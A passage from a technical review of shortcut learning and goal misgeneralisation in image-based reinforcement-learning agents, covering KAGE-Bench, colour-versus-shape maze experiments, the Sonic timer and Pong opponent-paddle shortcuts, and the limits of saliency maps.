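| DMC-VB (walking tasks) | Physics and reward | Background, camera position and agent colour |
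| Distracting Control Suite | Physics and reward | Nothing in most single-factor tests, except for the transparent floor |
| KAGE-Bench | Physics and reward within each pair | Usually nothing |

### Thirty-four controlled changes in one game

Cherepanov and colleagues presented KAGE-Bench at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 as a way to avoid these mixtures. Its game, KAGE-Env, scrolls sideways over ground that rises and falls in steps, and the agent can press left, right and jump in any combination. A single configuration file sets 93 parameters. The game includes 128 background images and 27 animated characters, and can also draw characters as plain shapes in 21 colours.

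KAGE-Bench consists of 34 pairs of configurations for this game, with one configuration in each pair for training and the other for testing. Both have the same physics and reward, so the theorem about induced state policies applies. The pairs cover six visual axes: the character's appearance, the background, distractors (extra figures or shapes that don't affect the game), filters over the whole image, lighting effects and the colour of the ground, which Cherepanov and colleagues call the layout.

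For each pair, they trained ten agents with PPO for 25 million steps. The game alone can run at up to 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor, with 65,536 copies in parallel. Training is much slower, at about 52,000 steps per second, because the network must process and learn from the images. All 340 training runs took about 500 hours of processor time.

| Visual axis | Pairs | Success with training appearance | Success with new appearance | Relative drop in success | Relative drop in distance |
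|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 87% | 12% |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80% | 21% |
| Ground colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 63% | 4% |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53% | 30% |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 31% | 4% |
| Character's appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21% | 2% |

With most filters, agents still got most of the way but rarely reached the 490 units that count as success.

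Effects varied widely within each axis, which the averages don't show. Turning the image grey reduced success from 1.00 to 0.02, while making the image coarser by a factor of three reduced success only from 0.67 to 0.44. Adding characters drawn from all 27 designs to the scenery left success at 0.80, but adding seven moving shapes that looked the same as the agent's character reduced it from 0.75 to 0.06.

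Cherepanov and colleagues intended to change only one parameter in each pair, but one pair replaces a teal circle with a pink line, which changes both colour and shape. The drop for that pair was 31%, about the same as the 30% for a change of shape alone and larger than the 14% for a change of colour alone. Ten agents per pair are too few to tell whether the colour change made any difference once the shape had changed.

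The summary by Cherepanov and colleagues measures variation between pairs, so it lists an uncertainty of zero for the ground-colour axis, which has only one pair (cyan to red). Across the ten agents, the standard error is 0.10 with the cyan ground and 0.08 with the red.

### How to read the averages

Most of the agents trained by Cherepanov and colleagues probably mastered the game completely, while a few hardly learned it. If nine of ten agents always succeed and one always fails, the mean success rate is 0.90 and the standard error is 0.10. With eight successful agents, the numbers are 0.80 and 0.13, and with seven they are 0.70 and 0.15. These combinations appear repeatedly in the training results, so a success rate of 0.90 probably does not mean that each agent finishes 90% of its episodes.

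When some agents never learn the game, the relative drop in success is more informative than the absolute one. Suppose two of ten agents never learn it, and the other eight always succeed with the training appearance but only half the time with the new one. The average success rates are 0.80 and 0.40. The relative drop of 50% matches the drop among the agents that learned the game, while the absolute drop of 0.40 understates it.

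The choice of statistic matters as well. Cherepanov and colleagues periodically test each agent during training, with 128 episodes for each appearance, and keep the best result for each measure. They then average these best results over the ten agents. Suppose an agent's success rates at five points in training are:

| Appearance | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
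| Training | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The reported rates would be 1.00 and 0.40, even though no version of the agent had both. Someone who chose a version by its success in training, without access to the new appearance, would pick one that succeeds in 5% to 15% of episodes with that appearance. Cherepanov and colleagues use the best score because performance on new images can peak at different times in different runs, and they want to know the most transfer a method can achieve. This is reasonable, but it makes the agents look more robust than a developer could expect them to be.

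Chance also raises the best score. If an agent's true success rate is 0.50, each result from 128 episodes has a standard error of about 0.044, and the best of five independent results will be about 0.55 on average. This helps explain why a few agents appear to do slightly better with the new appearance. It cannot explain the largest drops, where the best result is only 0.01 or 0.02, so no tested version of the agents coped with the change.

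Cherepanov and colleagues train agents on a black background and test them on a growing mixture of background colours, with one colour per episode. After white is added, each colour appears in half of the episodes, and after red is added, each appears in a third. If an agent always succeeds on black and never on any other colour, its success rate falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5 as the mixture grows. The curves may therefore fall steadily even if each new colour is equally hard.

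### One black background or something more varied

The average for backgrounds combines two very different groups of results:

| Background in training | Background in the test | Success in training | Success in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Random noise | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Black | Purple | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 |
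| Black | Any of 128 images | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| One image | Another image | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Three images | Another image | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The other three pairs repeat some of these changes with a skeleton as the character and give similar results. Success fell from 0.91 to 0.03 over the five pairs in which agents trained on black, but only from 0.89 to 0.83 over the other five. The overall test average of 0.42 is far from both 0.03 and 0.83.

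Cherepanov and colleagues conclude that more visual diversity in training reduces the gap. The results with coloured backgrounds fit this conclusion, but the number of backgrounds can't be the whole explanation, because agents trained on a single image did almost as well on another one. Even one image gives the network varied background pixels, because it contains many colours and by default slides across the screen at half the camera's speed.

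Black may also be a special case. A black pixel is zero in all three channels, and gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so black areas don't directly change these weights. The filters still learn from the ground and the character, and the network applies them to the whole image. On a purple background, they may produce strong signals where later layers have only ever received a constant. This explanation is plausible but untested. Training on a single purple background and testing on other colours would show whether the problem is specific to black or occurs with any uniform colour.

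It could also account for part of the effect of filters and lighting. The game's default background is black, so the agents in these tests probably trained on black. Adding brightness, noise or light makes black areas lighter, much as a new background would. But turning the image grey or shifting its hues leaves black unchanged, and success still fell to 0.02 with the grey image and 0.01 with the shifted hues.

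The 180-degree hue shift turns cyan into red, so it changes the ground roughly as the ground-colour pair does. Agents kept 37% of their success when only the ground was red, and 86% when only the character's colour changed. If the two effects were independent, agents would keep about 32% with both changes, but they kept about 1% after the hue shift. As in the experiments by Stone and colleagues, separate tests may underestimate the effect of changing several things at once, although the colours in the separate tests don't exactly match those after the hue shift.

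### A policy that never uses the image

A policy that holds down the right and jump buttons at every step succeeds in 59% of episodes. Cherepanov and colleagues don't specify which of the 34 pairs this figure refers to, but the choice of pair should not matter if the levels and physics are the same in all of them. The policy always presses the same buttons, so the background, filters and other features of the image cannot affect its path through a level.

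The success rate alone is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use the image, since an agent that succeeded 60% of the time might just be jumping constantly. The return distinguishes the two cases because, under the default settings, an agent loses 10 points for each step with the jump button pressed. Constant jumping loses 5,000 points over 500 steps, and the average return of that policy is about −5,000. The agents that trained on the game without filters and were later shown the grey image had an average return of −9 before the change. This is consistent with about six jumps per episode, since an agent earns 100 points for covering the full distance and loses 50 for time and 60 for six jumps.

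In 25 of the 34 pairs, the average success rate with the new appearance was below 0.59, so trained agents often did worse than a policy that ignores the screen. The penalty offers a simpler explanation than the new images actively misleading them, since it teaches an agent to jump only when the image shows a reason to. If a filter keeps the agent from detecting a step, it doesn't jump and gets stuck, whereas a policy that always jumps may get over the same step.

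The returns support this explanation. On a purple background, agents that had trained on black covered 183 units and had a return of −1,708. A character moves about one unit per step, so it would have been moving for 183 steps and stationary for 317. The game deducts 5 points for each stationary step, which makes

0.2 × 183 − 0.1 × 500 − 5 × 317 = −1,598.

The remaining 110 points correspond to about 11 jumps. This estimate is rough, because the best distance and the best return may come from different times in training, but it suggests that the agents stood still for most of the episode. That looks more like a breakdown than competent pursuit of another goal.

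### How far the results extend

KAGE-Bench covers one stylised game with no changes in camera angle or perspective. All the main results come from a small network with three convolutional layers, which receives a single frame and has no memory. A network with memory might pick out its own character among seven look-alikes by which one responds to the buttons, so the drop to 0.06 may largely reflect the lack of memory.

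Cherepanov and colleagues first tried many visual changes on the same kind of network, then selected 34 pairs with a range of large and small effects, so the pairs are not a random sample. If they had included more pairs with mild filters, the average for filters would have been better. They caution that the order of the axes may differ for other games and other families of agents.

### What a drop in performance proves

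A drop in performance after a visual change shows that an agent learned a shortcut only if nothing except the appearance changed. KAGE-Bench is designed to meet this condition. The driving test with new roads and rain also changes the driving required, and an agent that used the image perfectly on a highway might still be unable to handle a roundabout.

The new images must also contain the information that the task requires. The benchmark provides evidence that images with coloured backgrounds do. Agents trained on red, green and blue succeeded 65% of the time on purple, lime and indigo, where agents trained on black almost always failed. Agents trained on one background image could also play in front of another. There is no such comparison for the filters, because none of the main agents trained with them.

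Even if both conditions hold, the factor that changed must have been informative in training. The definition of a shortcut in *When Listening Becomes Easier* requires a statistical dependence between the task and the visual cue. In the platform game, the equivalent is a dependence between the correct action *A* and the background *Z*. The mutual information between two variables can't exceed the uncertainty, or entropy *H*, of either one:

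I_train(A; Z) ≤ H_train(Z).

If the background is always black during training, its entropy is zero, and so is its mutual information with the correct action. The agent could not have learned to choose its action from the background colour, because the colour was the same whether or not it had to jump. A background is also uninformative if the game picks one of three at random for each episode, independently of the level. The agent's failure on a purple background shows that it is fragile, but does not by itself show that it was following a cue.

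A factor that stays constant across training can still help an agent tell the parts of an image apart. In training, the ground was always cyan and the space above it was black, so the agent may have learned that cyan means ground and black means open space. That rule fails when the background becomes purple. Someone who wanted the agent to recognise ground by its position and outline could reasonably call the rule a shortcut. But the drop in success doesn't show that the agent learned it. A network could also fail on purple because its filters produce unfamiliar signals.

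To test for the rule, an experimenter could swap the two colours, so that the ground is black and the space above it is cyan. The ground is still at the bottom of the screen, so the image contains enough information to play. An agent that treats cyan as ground should jump on flat ground, because the cyan space ahead looks like a step up. At a real step up, the space ahead is black, so the agent should not jump and should get stuck. An agent that is merely confused has no particular reason to make both mistakes.

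The last requirement is therefore that the agent's behaviour matches the cue. SmolVLA, the small robot policy that failed most of its crossed episodes without ever following the camera cue, shows that a large drop can occur without this. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* reports separate results for images where the cue matches the label, conflicts with it or is suppressed. Applied to an agent, the three conditions should have roughly these results:

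| Policy | Cue matches the task | Cue is missing | Cue matches another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the intended rule | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Uses the cue | Succeeds | Guesses or falls back on a habit | Does the other task |
| Uses the intended rule but is fragile | Succeeds | May fail | Succeeds, or fails without favouring the other task |

Removing the cue is the least informative of these tests, because a policy that depended on the cue and one that is disrupted by the unfamiliar image may both fail. The conflict test distinguishes them better, and it uses only settings that the agent has met in training, so a policy is less likely to fail merely because something looks new. By contrast, the tests in KAGE-Bench mostly introduce an appearance that the agent has never encountered, and that appearance was never a cue for the correct action.

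Xing and colleagues propose counting any dependence on an irrelevant factor as a shortcut, and by that definition every one of these drops is evidence of one. But a developer who wants to fix the problem still needs to know which kind of failure it is. If an agent fails because it was trained only on black backgrounds, training on varied ones may be enough. If it follows a background that predicts the task, adding more backgrounds will help only if the background then stops predicting the task. A robot that trains with fifty backgrounds for one task and fifty different ones for another can still use the background to tell the tasks apart.

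If performance doesn't drop when one visual factor changes, that doesn't rule out dependence on the others. The agents that trained on three background images did equally well with a fourth, so they evidently don't depend on a particular background. They may still depend on cyan ground, which didn't change in the test.

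## Colour or shape: what maze agents learned to seek

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line randomly placed in a maze, then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 episodes, excluding cases where it could reach the gem only by passing through the red line. It still navigated competently, though it occasionally got stuck in a corner. The researchers concluded that it had generalised by colour rather than shape.

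### A place instead of an object

In other experiments by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned where the goal usually was and ignored what it looked like. Their CoinRun agents ran past the coin, and an agent trained in mazes where cheese was always in the upper right corner kept going to that corner after the cheese had moved. The yellow-line agent could not have learned to go to a fixed place, because the line's position was random.

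The CoinRun agents still responded to the coin to some extent. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident, and found that their agents reached visible coins somewhat more often than that. They also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. Over 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

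Putting the coin in an unusual place in a few training levels can change what these agents learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents ran past it much less often. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agents then collected coins anywhere in new levels. The preference for the corner was harder to remove. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, agents kept relying on the location until that region was quite large, possibly because an agent can go to the corner first and look for the cheese from there, which takes only a few extra steps.

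Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions may have no effect. If the best possible return in any level is 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training may stop before correcting this policy. In their grid-based version of the corner maze, agents trained on randomly drawn levels kept going to the corner unless at least about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere.

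### A smaller maze and over 1,000 agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek reproduced the yellow-line result with the original code, then looked for the reason. The line often vanished from the agent's small image. The colours also did not quite match, because the gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line and the red line contained a few yellow pixels. They redrew the objects in pure colours, with every channel at either 0 or 255. In the simplified five-by-five maze, each square is about 13 pixels wide in the agent's image, and both shapes are clearly visible.

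They trained 1,012 agents in this maze:

| Goal in training | Background | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Textured | 100 |
| Yellow line | Black | 100 |
| Yellow line | Grey | 100 |
| Red line | Black | 100 |
| Red line | Grey | 100 |
| White line | Black | 512 |

The agents in each row differed only in their random seed, and all of them played the same 1,000 new levels for each pair of test objects. With that many episodes, chance shifts an agent's measured preference by only one or two percentage points, so larger differences between agents are real.

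Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured preference as the share of episodes in which an agent reached a given object first. Because agents sometimes reach an object by accident, an agent that always heads for the gem should reach it first in about 80% of episodes, one that always heads for the line in about 20%, and one with no preference in 50%. They also recorded episode length to tell competent agents from confused ones. A trained agent reaches its goal in about 4 steps, while one moving at random takes 96.

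The first agent Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained in the simplified maze preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. So did most of the 100 agents trained on textured backgrounds, although several had no preference and were still competent. When the researchers tested the same agents with a green line instead of a red one, many preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. With a blue line, some agents became less competent.

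Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference between the results with a red line and those with a green line to whether each agent had learned to find the yellow line through the red channel or the green one. A simple preference for colour over shape should not produce this difference, since neither red nor green is yellow.

### What a single channel shows

The table gives each object's brightness in the two channels on a black background, and the object an agent would choose if it simply went to the brightest object in one channel.

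| Test objects | Red channel | Green channel | Red-channel agent goes to | Green-channel agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | 255 and 255 | 0 and 255 | Either | Gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | 0 and 255 | 255 and 255 | Gem | Either |
| Blue line and yellow gem | 0 and 255 | 0 and 255 | Gem | Gem |
| Red line and green line | 255 and 0 | 0 and 255 | Red line | Green line |

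The original result follows if most agents used the green channel, which shows the gem but not the red line. Background textures may have encouraged this. If a texture is bright in the red channel, a yellow line hardly stands out there, so the green channel is more useful for finding it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the textures favour some colours over others.

They tested this by training 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The results for the red and green lines against the gem became much more alike, as expected if the textures had caused the difference. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, about equal numbers preferred each. Many had no strong preference and had probably learned to use both channels. The agents that preferred the red line lost some competence, while those that preferred the green line did not, perhaps because of the colours of the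 walls or the mouse.

But the channel account does not explain every choice. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents that chose the green line over the yellow gem had learned to use the green channel. Both objects have a green value of 255, though, so an agent that used only that value would have no reason to prefer the line. These agents must have used something else, probably shape.

Suppose an agent has learned to look for diagonal lines in the green channel. Given a green line and a yellow gem, it goes to the line. Given a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem, because the red line does not appear in the green channel. The agent would seem to prefer shape in the first test and colour in the second, although it followed the same rule in both. Part of the apparent preference for colour may therefore come from agents that look for shape, but in only one channel.

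### Does the agent prefer colour to shape?

The original claim assumes that the agent could see both objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original result relatively weak because the line was so often missing. To estimate roughly how much this could matter, suppose the line is visible in 50% of levels and the gem in 80%, independently. Suppose also that an agent always goes to the only visible object and, if neither is visible, finds each first half the time.

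| What the agent does when both objects are visible | Share of episodes in which it reaches the gem first |
|---|---|
| Goes to the line | 45% |
| Goes to either equally often | 65% |
| Goes to the gem | 85% |

An agent with no preference would therefore appear to favour the gem. But the rate of 89% over 102 episodes has a 95% confidence interval of about 81% to 94%, which fits only the last row. The missing lines made the evidence look stronger than it was, but they probably did not create the preference. In the simplified maze, most agents still chose the gem over the red line when both were visible, which supports this.

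The claim also depends on a human notion of yellow. A person sees the gem as the right colour and the red line as the wrong one, but in the agent's input a red line differs from a yellow line only in the green channel. The test therefore compares a gem that matches the yellow line in all three colour channels with a red line that matches it in shape and in two of those channels.

The tests on black backgrounds cannot show whether an agent that uses a single colour channel prefers colour or shape. With pure colours, a line is either fully bright in that channel or absent from it, so the agent sees either a line that appears to have the right colour or no line at all. A fairer test would use a line that is visible in every channel but has an unfamiliar brightness.

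Finally, the preference varies from one training run to the next, whereas the claim implies that it is a property of the training method. The same code produced some agents that preferred the gem to the green line and others that preferred the line.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that, in this maze, most agents trained to reach a yellow line on textured backgrounds go to a yellow gem rather than a red line. It does not establish a general preference for colour.

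### What the channels leave unexplained

If the channel account is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because both choices suggest that the agent uses the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with a linear regression on the two preferences of the 100 agents trained on black backgrounds. The regression accounted for 56% of the variation between agents in their preference for the gem (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than the researchers had expected.

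Differences in the use of shape could explain some of the rest. Two agents might both prefer the red line to the green one because they use the red channel. Given the red line and the yellow gem, an agent that uses only brightness would pick the gem about 50% of the time, while one that looks for diagonal lines would pick it about 20%. Agent 8894, named after its random seed, preferred a green line to a red one and a red line to a yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well as colour.

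Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain the behaviour of agents trained to reach a red line on a black background. The researchers had expected no misgeneralization, because a red line is visible only in the red channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half of the agents pursued the line and about half pursued the gem. Both objects have a red value of 255, so brightness in the red channel does not favour either one.

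Another result from the same agents suggests a possible reason, though no experiment has tested it. Given a red line and a green or blue one, the agents reached the red line first in more than 80% of episodes. An agent that ignored the other line would run over it by accident in about 20% of episodes, so these agents seem to have gone around it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agents may have treated green and blue lines as walls. If some agents had learned to avoid anything green, they would also avoid a yellow line and go to the red gem, while agents that look for diagonal lines would go to the yellow line.

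Agent 1983 is even more puzzling because it trained on red lines but competently pursued a blue line, which does not appear in the red channel at all, when the alternative was green. It also slightly preferred a blue line to a red gem. Some agents trained on yellow lines did surprisingly well even when both objects were invisible, taking 38 steps on average instead of 96. They must have learned a way to search the maze that doesn't depend on seeing the goal.

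To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Agent 439 was the only highly competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent 2875 did worse than an agent moving at random when both lines were red, green or blue, although it strongly favoured purple lines. Two others had no preference between the white line and a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel.

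A strong preference over 1,000 levels is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though a search through thousands of measurements will find some oddities that are. Such agents are easy to miss. If one agent in 512 behaves like Agent 439, an experiment with ten agents has about a 2% chance of including one, and an experiment with 100 has about 18%.

### Later experiments with channels and shapes

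Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide more direct evidence that channels affect what an agent learns to seek. In one of their mazes, the agent is a mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which lies on a dish in most training levels. Instead of a picture, the agent receives channels, each a grid of ones and zeros showing where one kind of object is, so the experimenters can repeat the dish's position in as many channels as they like. With one channel each for the cheese and the dish, agents trained on random levels mostly learned to seek the cheese, even when few levels had the two apart. When the dish had extra channels, agents were much more likely to go to the dish.

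This is a clean test of availability, because the extra channels only repeat information that the agent already has. When the dish had six channels, agents needed the cheese and the dish to be apart in about 1% of training levels to learn to seek the cheese. Longer training reduced the required share a little. When the two were apart in 0.1% of levels, agents gradually stopped going to the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps helped little.

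In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) compare colour and shape more broadly. They trained agents in eight-by-eight mazes to reach a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring coloured black, red or blue. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including unfamiliar colours and shapes, with 100 episodes per pair. To summarise the results, they gave every object an Elo score, as in chess rankings. If one object scores 400 points more than another, the agent chooses it about 91% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties, so each agent's choices were fairly consistent.

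In these mazes, shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, so the result depends on which shape the agent was trained on.

Brown and Young also fitted a model that assigns each feature a strength: 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Black has a low strength because the walls are also black, so it is little help in finding the goal. Black lowers the average for colour, but three of the four shapes still rank above red and blue.

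The model also includes the effect of learning one feature on the value of another. Write K(x, y) for the total similarity between the features of objects *x* and *y*. If an agent starts without preferences and trains on a goal *g*, the model predicts that another object *x* will have the following share of the goal's value:

K(x, g) / K(g, g).

When the goal is a red cross, K(g, g) is 12.6. Its similarity is 7.9 to a blue cross and 3.7 to a red diamond, so the predicted shares are 63% and 29%. When the goal is a red diamond, the model predicts about 42% for both a blue diamond and a red cross. The actual agent strongly preferred red, so a single agent can differ greatly from the average pattern.

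What an agent learned earlier can also determine whether it appears to prefer colour or shape. Brown and Young took an agent trained on a red diamond and trained it further on a red cross. It valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did, and its preference for red became stronger. Seeking red already led it to the new goal, so it had little need to learn the new shape.

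These results don't directly contradict those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, because the networks, goals and colours differ. Brown and Young used colours that each occupy a single channel, so a blue cross has no bright channel in common with a red one. The floor could matter as well, because on a white floor red and blue crosses appear as the same dark cross in the green channel, where an agent could recognise the shape without using the object's colour. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each training sequence, so their averages, which cover many sequences, don't measure how often retraining the same agent would change its choice.

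### From small mazes to larger systems

Together, the experiments show that agents trained on images do not always prefer colour. The preference can change with the background, the shape, earlier training and the random seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, and that real images rarely contain pure colours with only one or two bright channels. They still expect more complex agents to show preferences between colour and shape.

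Variation across seeds probably occurs beyond maze agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point to work by Sellam and colleagues in which retraining language models with different seeds changed a measure of gender bias and produced visible outliers. Nobody can retrain the largest models hundreds of times to see how often this happens. A finding that is accurate for one such model may therefore not hold for a version retrained with the same data and code.

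## Game-playing agents that rely on the timer or the opponent

The maze experimenters deliberately chose goals whose colour and shape always went together, but commercial video games can contain misleading cues that nobody planned. Song and colleagues found one in Sonic the Hedgehog, where a character runs and jumps through levels from left to right while a scoreboard at the top left of the screen shows the time.

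### The clock in Sonic

The agents earned reward for moving right. They trained on 47 levels until their reward reached 5,000. Song and colleagues then tested them from various starting positions in 11 new levels. A saliency map, which shows the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer as well as clouds and other background objects.

Song and colleagues also trained an agent that received only the scoreboard, and its training reward still reached 5,000. They then trained agents on the normal picture with a black rectangle over the scoreboard. Covering the scoreboard raised the average reward in the new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for a network called NatureCNN, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for a more complex one called IMPALA. These gains were two to three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40.

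A clock can replace the rest of the picture if a level is deterministic, which means that the same button presses from the same start always have the same result. If s_t is the state at step *t*, a_t the action and *F* the rule of the game, then

s_(t+1) = F(s_t, a_t).

An agent whose button presses depend only on the clock therefore reaches the same state at step *t* in every attempt. If the character reaches a pit after 12 seconds, the rule "jump at 0:12" works as well as "jump at the edge of a pit", and the agent never has to recognise a pit. In a new level where the character reaches a pit after 9 seconds, it falls in because the agent is still waiting for 0:12.

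Agents try out different actions during training, so the clock is only an approximate guide to progress. Suppose the character has a 75% chance of advancing one unit at each step. After 400 steps, it has covered 300 units on average, with a standard deviation of 8.7. The clock would still give the character's rough position in the level, but not precisely enough to time every jump.

The agent that received only the scoreboard earned a high training reward without seeing the level. But the clock alone doesn't identify which of the 47 levels is on the screen, so either similar button presses work in many levels, or other parts of the scoreboard, such as the ring count, help distinguish them. An agent with a blank screen would be a useful control, since constant jumping was often sufficient in KAGE-Bench.

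Covering the scoreboard improved results in new levels but left most of the gap between training and test reward. For NatureCNN, the gap shrank by only about 2%, assuming that the agents with the covered scoreboard also reached a training reward of 5,000. Some of the remaining gap may come from the starting positions, which can leave less of a level to cross, and some from unfamiliar layouts. The agents may also have used the clouds, which the black rectangle did not hide.

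A more direct test would be to start a familiar level with the clock already at 0:30, so that the clock and the scenery conflict. An agent that relied on the clock would press the buttons it normally presses half a minute into the level, while one that relied on the scenery would play as usual.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that an agent can learn to place its paddle by the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. The researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames, and found a correlation of 0.996.

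A rough calculation shows that this is accurate enough to play well. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall and can move over a range of 156 pixels. If the ball's height is spread evenly over that range, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels. Estimating it from the opponent's height leaves a typical error of

45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels.

The paddle extends 8 pixels on either side of its centre, so a paddle centred on the estimate would cover the ball about 95% of the time. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue than the ball.

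Delfosse and colleagues discovered the shortcut using agents called SCoBots, whose decisions a person can read. A SCoBot receives a list of objects and their positions, calculates relations such as the vertical distance between two objects, and chooses an action using a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions. In their Pong example, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

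They then tested trained agents in a version of the game where the opponent was invisible but still playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary image-based networks fell to about the level of a random player, which loses by about 21 points. In the original game, the SCoBots had won by an average of 17 points and the image-based networks by 16.

Hiding the opponent also makes the picture unfamiliar, so this test alone can't distinguish a shortcut from fragility to unfamiliar images. A second version keeps the opponent visible but makes it stand still after it returns the ball. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) report in *HackAtari* that PPO agents went from winning by 16.0 points to losing by 12.6 in this version. Agents trained on it from the start won by 18.1, so the images contain enough information to play well. The change may even make the opponent weaker, since it can't move back into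 position while the ball travels towards the agent.

This is strong evidence that the PPO agents depended on the usual link between the opponent and the ball. But the score doesn't show where they moved their paddles. To confirm that they were following the opponent, an experimenter could record how often an agent's paddle stopped level with the opponent's when the ball was elsewhere.

The cue in Pong is an object, the opponent's paddle, and the shortcut depends on its position relative to the agent's own paddle. This means the shortcut is not low-level, although a paddle's vertical position alone is easy to read from the pixels. The SCoBots learned the shortcut from a list of objects, without processing an image. A better description of the scene does not necessarily prevent a shortcut, because it may include the misleading object.

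Random timing would also affect the two cues differently. If the game sometimes delayed the character in Sonic, the clock would become a worse guide to its position. Delfosse and colleagues trained their Pong agents in a game that randomly repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, but the agents still learned to rely on the opponent. The opponent reacts to the ball's actual position, so its movements still indicate where the ball is when the agent's own actions are randomly delayed.

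### What a saliency map can show

Before these tests, saliency maps had suggested that the Pong agents were playing for the right reasons. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which are the objects a person would watch. One common way to make such a map is to blur a small region *R* of an image *o* and measure how much the network's output *z* changes:

saliency of R = |z(o) − z(o with R blurred)|.

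A high value means that blurring the region affects the output, but it doesn't show how the network uses what is there. Suppose two agents move their paddles to the height

w · (ball's height) + (1 − w) · (opponent's height),

with w = 0.9 for one agent and w = 0.1 for the other. Both play well in the original game, where the two heights are almost the same. A map would highlight the ball and the opponent for both agents, though with different strengths. If the opponent then stops 60 pixels away from the ball's height, the first agent's paddle is 6 pixels off and still hits the ball, while the second agent's is 54 pixels off.

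Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain the behaviour of game-playing agents. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. In all 46, researchers took the highlighted regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

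Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Researchers had suggested that agents learn to aim at a "tunnel", a gap through the bricks that lets the ball reach the top rows. A saliency map highlighted the tunnel, but when Atrey and colleagues reflected the brick pattern from left to right, the map did not highlight the relocated tunnel in the same way. Reflecting the ball and the paddle as well did not restore the highlighting. This counts against the idea that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but it leaves open whether the agent had learned to use a tunnel in one particular place. Counting how often the ball went through each tunnel would test the agent's play more directly than comparing saliency maps.

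Atrey and colleagues also explain why blurring pixels is a poor substitute for changing the game. Making a saliency map involves intervening on the image after the game has drawn it. This may create an image that no state of the game could produce, and the network's response to it may mean little. If an experimenter moves the bricks in the latent state instead, the rendering function draws a normal picture of the new arrangement.

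Changing the game state can also change something relevant besides the factor being tested, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, making the Pong opponent stand still affects how well it plays as well as where its paddle is. This side effect probably makes the game easier, so it can't explain why the agents lost.

The main kinds of evidence from Sonic and Pong support different conclusions:

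| Evidence | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A saliency map highlights the cue | The network's output depends on those pixels | The agent may use the object as its designer intended |
| An agent that receives only the cue earns full reward in training | The cue is sufficient for training | The task may need little information, and an agent with the full picture may use something else |
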